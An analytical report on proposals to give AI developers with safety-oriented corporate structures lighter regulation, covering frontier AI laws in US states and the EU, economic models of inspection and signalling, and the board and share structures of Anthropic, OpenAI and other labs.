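# Should AI companies with safety-oriented corporate structures face lighter regulation?

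## The proposal and the background it needs

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, differ in who owns and controls them. Google develops AI inside an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI and Anthropic chose less common legal structures, and both gave safety as a reason. Governments have begun to place duties on frontier developers, such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. Some legal scholars have proposed lighter duties for companies whose structures are designed to protect safety.

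This report examines the version of the proposal that two University of Minnesota law professors made in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) wrote that regulators could waive or loosen certain requirements for companies with stronger governance. In their example, companies must test their products for safety, and a regulator could give a company with a preferred structure more leeway in designing its tests, or could scrutinize those tests less often. A general name for this is governance-contingent regulation, in which the burden on a company depends on who controls it and under what rules. Regulatory relief is the reduction in that burden, and it could also mean fewer inspections, faster review, less reporting or some protection from liability.

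McDonnell and Rozenshtein start from doubts about conventional regulation. Regulators usually know less than the companies they oversee, and the gap may be wider in AI because the field moves so fast. Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator, may be worse when people outside the field do not understand the risks. AI research can also move abroad, out of a national regulator's reach, and governments in an arms race might become the most dangerous actors. So they look for some self-restraint inside the company to supplement the rules. They argue that ordinary for-profit corporations are poorly placed to supply it because law and custom push managers toward profit when it conflicts with safety.

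A company that restrains itself still has to survive competition from rivals that don't. For-profit rivals can promise investors more, which helps them raise the huge sums needed for computing power, and they can outbid a nonprofit for engineers. If the cautious company falls behind, its caution protects nobody from a catastrophe at a rival. Lighter rules could offset these disadvantages or, if the relief were large enough, give companies with safer governance an advantage.

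The accuracy argument for lighter regulation is that a regulator with limited staff should give less attention to companies that need less. The subsidy argument, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein rely on, is that relief should reward companies for adopting and keeping a structure that puts them at a disadvantage in the market. The two arguments can support different amounts of relief. A small reduction in oversight might match what a company needs but be too small to affect its choice of structure, while a reduction large enough to affect that choice may remove useful supervision.

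The two authors write that their idea makes sense only if a governance structure has some notable effect in discouraging bad risk-taking, and they think it is still unclear whether the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic do. They would keep the preferred companies under regulation, and they warn that an unusual structure could give regulators a false sense of security. They would also let regulators ask for something in return, such as one or a few government-appointed directors or observers on the board. They mention a federal charter for AI developers and a preference in government contracts as other ways to achieve the same goal.

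McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe the scheme as a possible variant of responsive regulation, an approach that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in their 1992 book of that name. Its best-known image is a pyramid, in which the regulator begins at the base with persuasion, moves up to warnings and then penalties if the company does not cooperate, and keeps the loss of a licence for the top. If the company improves its conduct, the regulator moves back down. The regulator in this model responds to conduct, whereas under the AI proposal it would respond at least partly to legal form, which a company can have before it has done anything.

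### Directors, shareholders, charters and the alternatives to them

A corporation is a legal person separate from its shareholders, the people who put money into it. Their shares usually carry votes, which they use to elect a board of directors. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. The company also files a founding document, the charter, with the state. The charter sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes attached to each class, so whoever can amend it can in time change most of these other arrangements.

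Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where the prevailing norm is that directors should maximize shareholders' financial returns. But under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors' decisions in most circumstances, which gives a safety-minded board considerable discretion. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that other norms and habits still keep managers focused on profit.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It can earn a surplus but must put the money back into its mission, and its board typically chooses its own successors. Its directors therefore face no pressure from investors, but there are also no shareholders to vote them out or sue them for neglecting their duties. The organization also can't raise money by selling shares, which is a severe handicap in a business that needs this much capital.

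The public benefit corporation, or PBC, falls between the two. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those its conduct affects. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the form is weak on its own because it relies on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, all of which a company bent on profit can treat as a pretext. They see more promise in arrangements that give a nonprofit board or a group of trustees power over who the directors are, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did when they wrote.

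### Structure, practice and record

Corporate structure means the legal rules that determine who owns a company, who appoints and removes its directors, what purpose the directors must serve, and who can change those rules. It is easy to confuse with a company's practices and record, which are also called governance. A charter clause that lets trustees with no financial stake elect directors is part of the structure. Bringing in outside experts to test each model before release is a practice, meaning a procedure the company follows, and five years of reporting every serious incident on time is part of the company's record.

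A regulator could attach relief to any of these, but the quality of the evidence differs. A lawyer can read a company's structure from the day it files its papers, but structure is only indirect evidence of the behaviour the regulator cares about. Practice is more direct evidence but takes more work to check, because someone has to look inside the company repeatedly. A record is the most direct, but it is nearly empty for rare disasters, since even a careless developer could go years without one. The American state laws described below, for example, define a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

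### The burdens that relief could lighten

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, and the three laws share their main definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

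California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours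 if lives are in imminent danger.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

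Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits. The statute, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and disclosure duties, and assess its internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for them.

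The European Union's AI Act covers more models than the state laws do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares the two approaches. Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models that took at least 10^23 operations to train must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model took at least 10^25 operations, or the European AI Office designates it directly, its provider must also evaluate it, assess and mitigate its risks, report incidents, and provide cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice explains the requirements in more detail and includes a commitment to outside evaluation.

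The US has no comparable federal statute, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in June 2026. Under the order, national security agencies use classified benchmarks to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, stresses that the order creates no licence, compulsory testing or government veto. However, the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, calls the scheme voluntary "in name only".

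The proposal's leading example, more leeway in designing safety tests, would give developers less under these laws than it seemed to in 2024. Such leeway is valuable only where the state prescribes tests, and the three state laws do not. A developer in California already writes its own framework and chooses its own methods, and the state mainly requires it to follow what it wrote. There is more room to relax the Illinois audits, the quarterly summaries on internal use, the outside evaluations under the European code and the 30 days of government access. Several of these requirements allow people outside the company to check on the developer.

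### Whether any of these burdens depends on corporate structure

None of the published state rules reduces a developer's safety duties because of who controls it. Those duties depend on computing power and revenue. New York and Illinois both define a "person" to include any nongovernmental organization, so a nonprofit that trains a frontier model has the same duties as a listed company with the same computing power and revenue. Corporate structure matters only in the revenue test, which includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning entities under common control. A nonprofit parent and its for-profit subsidiary therefore count together and cannot fall below the threshold by splitting into separate entities.

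New York's law comes closest to exempting organizations by type. It does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, or to Empire AI, a research consortium. Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that California has no such exemption. New York's exemption does not cover a nonprofit AI lab that is not an accredited college, regardless of how its board is designed.

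One small disclosure requirement does vary with ownership. In New York and Illinois, a privately held developer must name everyone who has owned 5 percent or more of it at any time in the past five years, while a publicly traded developer only has to name holders of 50 percent or more. This difference has no evident connection with safety.

CSIS describes computing power and designation by the AI Office as the European Union's triggers, and does not mention corporate form. The federal arrangement is harder to judge because the White House did not release the detailed framework it finalized in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) still listed which models it covers as an unknown in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...*. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework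 treats companies differently based on their structure.

Legislators and regulators have been willing to lighten burdens on other grounds. Under all three state laws, a developer can satisfy the incident-reporting rules by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent, though Illinois also requires the federal regime to include independent audits. Signatories of the European code may skip the outside evaluator when a model is similar to one already considered safe, or when they cannot find a qualified expert. An Illinois bill separate from SB 315 would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it meets conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. In these cases, relief depends on a developer's practices or a model's features. Relief based on corporate structure would be new to frontier AI law,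 at least to the part of it that is public.

### The argument in five premises

The case for lighter regulation can be set out as five premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true, so showing that some corporate structures are good isn't enough to establish it.

1. A safety-oriented structure makes a lab safer, or reveals that it is safer.
2. A regulator can verify that a company has the structure.
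3. The relief gives up little safety.
4. Rewarding the structure does not hollow it out.
5. The reward does not dull the vigilance of regulators and others who watch the company.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent. They are not independent, and some depend on how large the regulatory relief is, so this figure only illustrates how the conclusion can be doubtful even when each premise sounds plausible.

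Verification looks like the easiest of the five, since a charter is a document that regulators can read. But the reasons for the proposal include regulators' lack of expertise to judge a lab's safety tests and the risk that the industry will capture them. If those concerns are right, regulators may also misjudge a complex set of trusts and share classes designed by the lab's own lawyers. Defenders of the proposal have to argue that reading a charter is easier than evaluating a model. California's legislature has shown some concern for the general problem by requiring the state, when it reviews who its law covers, to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer.

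How much safety is lost by lightening regulation depends on which duty is relaxed. Auditing a company every second year is a very different concession from letting it report incidents late. The competition argument also matters here, because relief that slightly weakens oversight of one company might still make the industry safer if it led several others to adopt better structures. This would only happen if the structures change how companies behave.

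The effect of offering relief depends on which half of the first premise holds. If the structure causes safety, say because directors whom investors cannot remove are more willing to delay a release, then a company that adopts it purely to win relief still becomes safer, provided that the structure is genuine. But if the structure only reveals safety, because until now only founders who cared about safety would accept its drawbacks, then relief makes it a less reliable signal for regulators. Relief offsets some of those drawbacks, so founders who care less about safety will adopt the structure too.

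## Kinds of regulatory relief and the incentives they create

Lighter regulation can mean anything from one less form to file to immunity from lawsuits. The options differ in how much harm could go unnoticed and in whether the regulator could restore a lifted duty in time to prevent it.

### What each kind of relief gives up

Reducing paperwork is usually the least risky concession. If a company stops filing a quarterly summary but keeps the underlying records, the regulator can ask for them later and can reinstate the requirement within months. Dropping a filing is riskier when it is the regulator's only source of information. Outsiders can't observe how a developer uses an unreleased model internally, so without the summaries that California requires on internal use, a problem could grow for a long time before anyone outside the company heard of it.

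Less frequent inspection lets faults last longer. If every inspection finds the fault, a regulator that inspects with probability 0.6 in each period will take 1.7 periods on average to find it, while one that inspects with probability 0.2 will take five. Moving the Illinois audit from every year to every second year would double the gap between audits, and a developer could release several models in that time. The regulator can go back to the old schedule, but that won't undo any harm done in the interval. The regulator may lose less from inspecting less often if each inspection is more thorough. Heyes (2000) argues in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of environmental enforcement, that frequent inspections give companies a reason to invest in hiding violations, such as by building clean areas to show the inspector, whereas thorough ones push them toward equipment that is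 easier to inspect.

With a faster review, the regulator loses whatever the extra days would have revealed. If it misses a problem, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still withdraw it, but if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), other people keep their copies. Cutting short the federal government's 30 days of early access would therefore be a much larger concession for a model with published weights.

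Letting companies design their own safety tests can hide more than any of these other kinds of relief, because a weak test still produces a pass, which looks like evidence of safety. A regulator that skips an inspection knows it hasn't checked, but one that sees a pass has no obvious reason to order a better test, even though it could at any time.

Relief from liability leaves inspections and filings unchanged, but it weakens the company's motive to be careful and removes lawsuits, which often force a company to disclose what it knew. Heyes points out that a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability is already a weak deterrent to disasters that would cost many times the company's assets. A liability shield therefore reduces deterrence more for harms that the company could have paid for. Legislators can repeal the shield, though usually only for future conduct.

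The largest privilege is permission to operate at all. In the extreme version of their proposal, McDonnell and Rozenshtein would let only companies with a preferred structure develop AI, and a federal regulator could revoke their charters for unsafe behaviour. The companies would still be regulated, so this gives up no oversight. But if the regulator prefers the wrong structure, every lawful developer in the country will have it. Revocation is also so drastic that a regulator may hesitate to use it against a company that many customers depend on.

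### Relief that only careful companies want

Offering regulatory relief can improve safety even if it doesn't change how any company behaves, provided that only careful companies find the condition worth meeting. The regulator can then tell which companies are careful and send its inspectors to the others. Economists call this screening when the side without the information sets the terms first, as a regulator would, and signalling when the informed side chooses what to display.

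Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the logic for employers, who can see an applicant's diploma but not their productivity. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. Education doesn't make either group more productive, and each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so a diploma raises any worker's pay by 1. If the employer requires 1.5 units, the diploma costs the more productive workers 0.75 and the less productive workers 1.5, so only the more productive get one. If the requirement is 0.8 units, everyone gets a diploma and it carries no information. If it is 2.5, nobody does. The requirement separates the groups only between 1 and 2 units, and this range exists only because education costs the less productive workers more.

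The same reasoning applies to a safety-oriented corporate structure. In the cases below, a company adopts the structure if it gains more from the relief than it loses from the structure.

| Case | Yearly value of relief | Cost to a careful company | Cost to a careless company | Who adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The structure restrains the company | 10 | 6 | 14 | Careful only |
| Same structure, more relief | 16 | 6 | 14 | Both |
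| The structure exists mostly on paper | 10 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| The structure is very burdensome | 10 | 12 | 20 | Neither |

A genuine safety structure might well cost a careless company more than a careful one, because a company that plans many profitable but risky releases loses the most when directors can block them. If the directors can't block anything, the main cost left is legal fees, which are about the same for every company. The structure therefore helps separate careful companies from careless ones only if it restrains the companies that adopt it, so a regulator still has to check whether it does.

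In the table, relief is worth the same to both companies, which is roughly right for paperwork but wrong for inspections. Suppose the regulator lowers the probability of inspection from 0.6 to 0.2, each inspection costs the company 5 in staff time, and the fine for a violation is 15. A careful company that obeys the rules saves 2 per period. A careless company that breaks them saves 8, made up of the same 2 plus 6 in expected fines. To attract only the careful company, the structure would have to cost it less than 2 and cost the careless one more than 8. Fewer inspections are therefore a poor reward if the aim is to sort companies, because those that break the rules gain more from them.

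Using relief to sort cautious companies from careless ones also conflicts with the subsidy argument, which requires relief large enough to offset the structure's disadvantages in the market. In the table's first case, relief separates the companies only if it is worth between 6 and 14. If a cautious company needs relief worth 16 to stay competitive, careless companies will adopt the structure too.

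In Spence's signaling model, an employer eventually sees how productive its workers are and corrects any false beliefs about diplomas. An AI regulator may not be able to do the same, because catastrophes are too rare to show whether its beliefs about safety-oriented structures are right.

Comparing the records of companies with different structures wouldn't settle the matter either. A later survey, Spence's *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981), compares a model in which education only reveals productivity with one in which education creates it. Both models lead to the same schooling and salaries. Telling them apart requires knowing how productive the uneducated workers would have been with an education, and the educated workers without one. For AI, that means finding careless companies with safety-oriented structures and careful companies without them. Such cases are scarce because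 there are few frontier developers and most of them chose their own structures.

### Relief that makes companies change

Relief can also give companies an incentive to adopt a structure they would otherwise have rejected. The regulator has to weigh that benefit against the harm from reduced oversight, including at companies that would have had the structure anyway. Suppose four companies receive relief, and two of them already had the structure. If the lost oversight adds 3 units of expected harm at each company, or 12 in total, the policy reduces harm overall only if the structure prevents more than 6 units at each of the two new adopters. This problem applies to the AI proposal because OpenAI and Anthropic chose unusual structures before anyone offered them relief. A regulator could reduce it by giving relief only for improvements beyond what a company already has, although that would penalize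 the companies that moved first.

Rewards for good governance can backfire even when the governance works as intended. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a corporation that designs its manager's pay to maximize profit after fines, when the fines are too low to deter misconduct. The government discounts fines for corporations that set up compliance programmes, which make detection more likely. In this model, deep discounts can increase total harm. Misconduct may end sooner, but it becomes more profitable, so the corporation engages in more of it while it lasts.

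Suppose a company without a compliance programme faces a 0.3 chance of detection and a fine of 15, for an expected fine of 4.5. Adopting a programme doubles the chance of detection to 0.6, but the government cuts the fine to 6 in return. The expected fine falls to 3.6, which makes misconduct more profitable. Generous enough liability relief for AI developers could have the same effect.

The result depends on the corporation's internal governance serving its shareholders. Directors whom shareholders don't choose might refuse to write pay contracts that reward profitable misconduct. A safety-oriented structure could therefore make liability relief less dangerous than at an ordinary corporation, if those directors control executive pay.

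### Harrington's two inspection groups

In the standard economic model, as Heyes sets it out, a company obeys a rule if compliance costs no more than the expected penalty, which is the probability of inspection multiplied by the fine. Regulators often can't raise the fine high enough because statutes cap it, very large penalties seem unfair, or the company couldn't pay. New York's ceiling of $3 million for a repeat violation, for example, is less than 0.6 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

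American environmental regulators in the 1980s seemed to get more compliance than this model predicts. Heyes cites Connecticut, where officials knew of about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties, averaging $221, in only 21 cases. Yet companies complied most of the time. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, offered an explanation in which the regulator bases a company's future treatment on its present conduct.

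The regulator in this model divides companies into a trusted group, which it inspects rarely, and a strict group, which it inspects often. If it catches a trusted company in violation, it moves that company to the strict group, and it may move the company back if a later inspection finds it compliant.

Suppose compliance costs 10 per period and the fine for a violation is 15 in both groups. The regulator inspects with probability 0.2 in the trusted group and 0.6 in the strict group. It always moves a company from the strict group back to the trusted group after finding it compliant. Companies discount the future by a factor of 0.9, so a cost of 10 next period counts as 9 today. The expected fine is 3 in the trusted group and 9 in the strict group. Both are below the compliance cost of 10, so a company that looked only at the current period would never comply.

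A company that looks ahead can choose among four strategies. Let T be the total discounted cost of violating when trusted and complying when strict, for a company that starts in the trusted group, and let S be the cost of the same strategy for one that starts in the strict group. Then:

T = 3 + 0.9 × (0.8T + 0.2S)

S = 10 + 0.9 × (0.6T + 0.4S)

The solution is T = 45.4 and S = 53.9. Similar equations give the costs of the other strategies.

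| Strategy | Cost from the trusted group | Cost from the strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 100 | 100 |
| Always violate | 68.6 | 90 |
| Comply when trusted, violate when strict | 100 | 90 |
| Violate when trusted, comply when strict | 45.4 | 53.9 |

Whichever group a company starts in, it spends least by violating the rules while in the trusted group and complying while in the strict group. In the strict group, compliance costs 1 more than the expected fine, but it gives the company a 0.6 chance of returning to the trusted group. Returning is worth 8.5, or 7.7 after discounting, so a 0.6 chance of it is worth 4.6.

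The groups settle at sizes where equal numbers of companies move each way. The regulator demotes 20 percent of the trusted group in each period and promotes 60 percent of the strict group, so three-quarters of companies end up trusted and one-quarter strict. A quarter of companies therefore comply at any time. The average inspection rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.3. If the regulator instead inspected every company at that rate, the expected fine would be 4.5 and no company would comply.

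A uniform rate is easy to improve on, however. With the same number of inspections, the regulator could pick 45 percent of the companies, inspect them with probability two-thirds and ignore the rest. The expected fine for the chosen companies would be 10, just enough to make them comply. But this works only because the fine of 15 exceeds the cost of compliance. If compliance cost 18, no fixed inspection rate would make companies comply, but those in the strict group under Harrington's scheme still would. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derives general thresholds for models of this kind. With the numbers used here, a company always complies if its cost is below 3, complies only in the strict group if its cost is between 3 and about 20.6, and never complies above that.

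### What the model implies for relief based on structure

Companies comply in Harrington's model because their status depends on their conduct. If the regulator permanently assigned companies to the same two groups based on their charters, the expected fines would still be 3 and 9, and no company would comply. If companies could earn trusted status once and keep it whatever they did, they would comply until they were promoted and violate from then on. Relief based on corporate structure alone works in much the same way, because a safety violation doesn't change a company's charter. A regulator could fix this by making the structure an entry requirement and withdrawing relief for bad conduct, and the incentive to comply after entry would then come from the conduct rule.

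Even a threat of demotion may not make trusted companies comply. In the example they all violate, because a company that always complies pays 10 per period in either group and so loses nothing if it is demoted. The threat is stronger if companies in the strict group bear an extra burden B, such as audits and filings that trusted companies avoid. Demotion would then cost a company that otherwise always complies B/0.64 in discounted terms. The company complies in the trusted group if 3 + 0.9 × 0.2 × B/0.64 is at least 10, so B must be about 25 per period, two and a half times the cost of compliance. If the regulator inspected the trusted group with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, a burden of about 7 would be enough. This is a reason to exempt trusted companies from paperwork but keep inspecting them, since inspections make violators more likely to lose the exemption.

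Harrington's scheme also concentrates violations in the trusted group. In the example, every inspection there finds a violation and every inspection in the strict group finds none. A pollution regulator might accept this, because many small violations add up to a tolerable amount of harm and the alternative is even less compliance. It would be unacceptable where a single incident could kill many people. Friesen shows that if the regulator wants full compliance, dividing companies into two groups that differ only in inspections and fines has no advantage over treating them all alike.

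These conclusions assume that all companies face the same costs. If some companies care enough about safety that compliance costs them less than 3, they comply in both groups, and a corporate structure that identified them would help the regulator decide whom to trust. Raymond (1999) reconsiders Harrington's results in a paper with the same main title, *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, and finds that they may not hold when companies differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs, as would be the case in AI regulation.

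### Extensions and tests

Economists have changed the rules for moving between groups in several ways. In a 1984 paper on tax evasion, Joseph Greenberg proposed a third group for repeat offenders that nobody can leave. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, note that this can reduce violations dramatically, but only if inspectors never make mistakes. If they sometimes accuse a compliant company, every company eventually ends up in the third group. Friesen's scheme moves companies into the strict group at random and lets them out only after an inspection finds them compliant. This saves money because the regulator doesn't need to inspect the trusted group, but the scheme becomes unworkable if compliance is expensive or the regulator wants a high compliance rate.

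In *Regulatory dealing* (1999), Heyes and Rickman explain the same puzzle as Harrington with a different bargain, in which the regulator tolerates violations of one rule in exchange for compliance with another. Suppose each of two rules costs 15 to obey and the fine for breaking either is 10. A company certain to be fined would break both and pay 20. If the regulator offers to overlook one violation when the company obeys the other rule, the company accepts and pays 15. But a company that could obey each rule for less than 10 would have obeyed both, and the same deal lets it stop obeying one. Trading relief for a corporate structure carries a similar risk when the regulator can't tell which companies would have behaved well anyway.

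Laboratory experiments support the general mechanism, though people respond less sharply than the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 undergraduates repeatedly choose whether to comply or violate. Participants in the trusted group faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the strict group faced a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. In the most relevant condition, compliance cost 200, more than the expected fine of 150 in the strict group, but strict-group participants who were inspected and found compliant had a 90 percent chance of moving to the trusted group. The theory predicted that participants would always violate in the trusted group and always comply in the strict group. They violated 89 percent of the time in the trusted group and 37 percent in the strict group. When the chance of leaving the strict group fell to 10 percent, violations there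 rose to 49 percent, although the theory predicted 100 percent.

Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap by assuming that people make mistakes, but make fewer when they have more to lose. Under the cheapest version of Harrington's scheme, companies in the strict group are only slightly better off complying, so decision-makers who sometimes err would comply only about half the time. A regulator should therefore make the reward for compliance larger than the theory requires.

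In *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) compared Harrington's and Friesen's schemes with random auditing and found a trade-off between more compliance and fewer inspections. Cason and Gangadharan report that Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections, and that participants under Harrington's scheme complied 12 percent of the time in the trusted group and 75 percent in the strict group. Violations were thus concentrated in the trusted group in both experiments, though their procedures differed.

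The best evidence from real companies concerns air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency designates serious or repeat offenders as "high priority violators" and subjects them to more inspections and higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated how industrial plants respond to this system and simulated removing it. If the agency stopped escalating but collected the same total fines, pollution damages would rise by 164 percent. It would have to raise fines by 519 percent to keep damages at their current level without escalation. Making scrutiny depend on conduct therefore has large benefits in this case, but the agency oversees thousands of plants, and their violations are fairly common. An AI regulator would oversee only a few frontier developers, and catastrophes are very rare, so it would have to base a developer's status on smaller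 failures, such as late incident reports or departures from a published safety framework.

A 2019 draft of *Escalation of Scrutiny* describes how the system worked at one Texas oil refinery. In 2011 a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other pollutants, and the refinery became a high priority violator. When it had another release the next year, similar to earlier minor ones, regulators doubled the fine. The refinery lost that status in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control, including better emissions monitoring. The draft estimates that the designation costs an average plant as much as a fine of $10,900 per quarter, not counting the cost of inspections and actual fines.

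## What the corporate structures of AI labs bind

The leading AI labs differ in how much their corporate structures restrain them. Anthropic and OpenAI designed theirs partly to restrain themselves. xAI had a weaker version and gave it up. Google and Meta have no structure specific to safety.

| Lab | Who chooses and removes directors | Who can change the rules | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
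| Anthropic | A trust controls three of seven seats and the founders' votes control three; the last needs consent from both sides | The board and shareholders; founders and employees together can override the trust | Management and the board |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The board and shareholders, within commitments to two state attorneys general | Management, the board and the foundation's safety committee |
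| xAI | Its owner, SpaceX | SpaceX | Management and SpaceX |
| Google | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, where two founders hold just over half the votes | Alphabet's board and shareholders | Management and the board |
| Meta | Shareholders, with about 60 percent of votes held by Mark Zuckerberg | The board and shareholders | Management and the board |

### What a public benefit corporation must do

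Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26 before selling shares to the public.

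Delaware's statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, but it sets no weights for the three. A director meets this duty by making an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A board that considered the public's interest and then released a risky model for revenue would probably be safe from liability, and so would a board that held the model back. PBC status therefore protects directors who want to put safety first but does little to make other directors do so.

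The protection matters most when someone offers to buy the company. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he offered far more than advisers thought it was worth. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), thinks the directors would therefore have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a PBC could have taken that concern into account.

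Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of shares. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). At that price, $2 million buys about 22,500 shares, so many investment funds could bring a case. Directors of a PBC owe members of the public no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit, so the public cannot sue. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that PBC status lets directors consider other people's interests without making directors accountable to those people.

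A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. It does not have to publish the report or have an outsider assess it unless its charter requires that. Anthropic plans to go beyond the minimum by publishing a report every year. The first, Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), closes with commentary from the company's trustees.

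A company can also give up PBC status fairly easily. Until 2020 a Delaware PBC needed a two-thirds shareholder vote to become an ordinary corporation, but now it needs only board approval and a simple majority, unless its charter requires more. A company can reword its purpose too. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's charters and found that in the 2021 version the company promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

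### Anthropic's trust and founders

PBC status leaves shareholders the power to choose directors. Anthropic moved part of that power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it also gave its seven founders a special share. The company now has five classes of stock. In the table below, "general vote" means the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

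| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
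| T | The trust | Election and removal of the trust's directors | No |

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Zinner reports that sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, and can renew their one-year terms without limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four sitting trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

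The founders' Class F share has no economic value, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Lichtenberg notes that the founders could give away 98 percent of their shares and still control the general vote. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company.

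Anthropic says the trust elects a majority of the board, which is true only if one counts a seat that the trust cannot fill alone. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three directors directly, and the general vote, in which the founders hold a majority, elects another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. Ortutay reports that the founders are expected to control that committee. The final prospectus, as Zinner describes it, kept an additional approval requirement for one of the trust's four seats.

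Suppose the trustees wanted to stop a release that management favoured. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1 gives them no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They could advise against the release or replace their three directors with people who opposed it, but replacing their directors would secure only three of seven votes. The fourth would have to come from the seventh director or from someone elected by the founders. The founders also can't form a majority without the seventh director or one of the trust's three.

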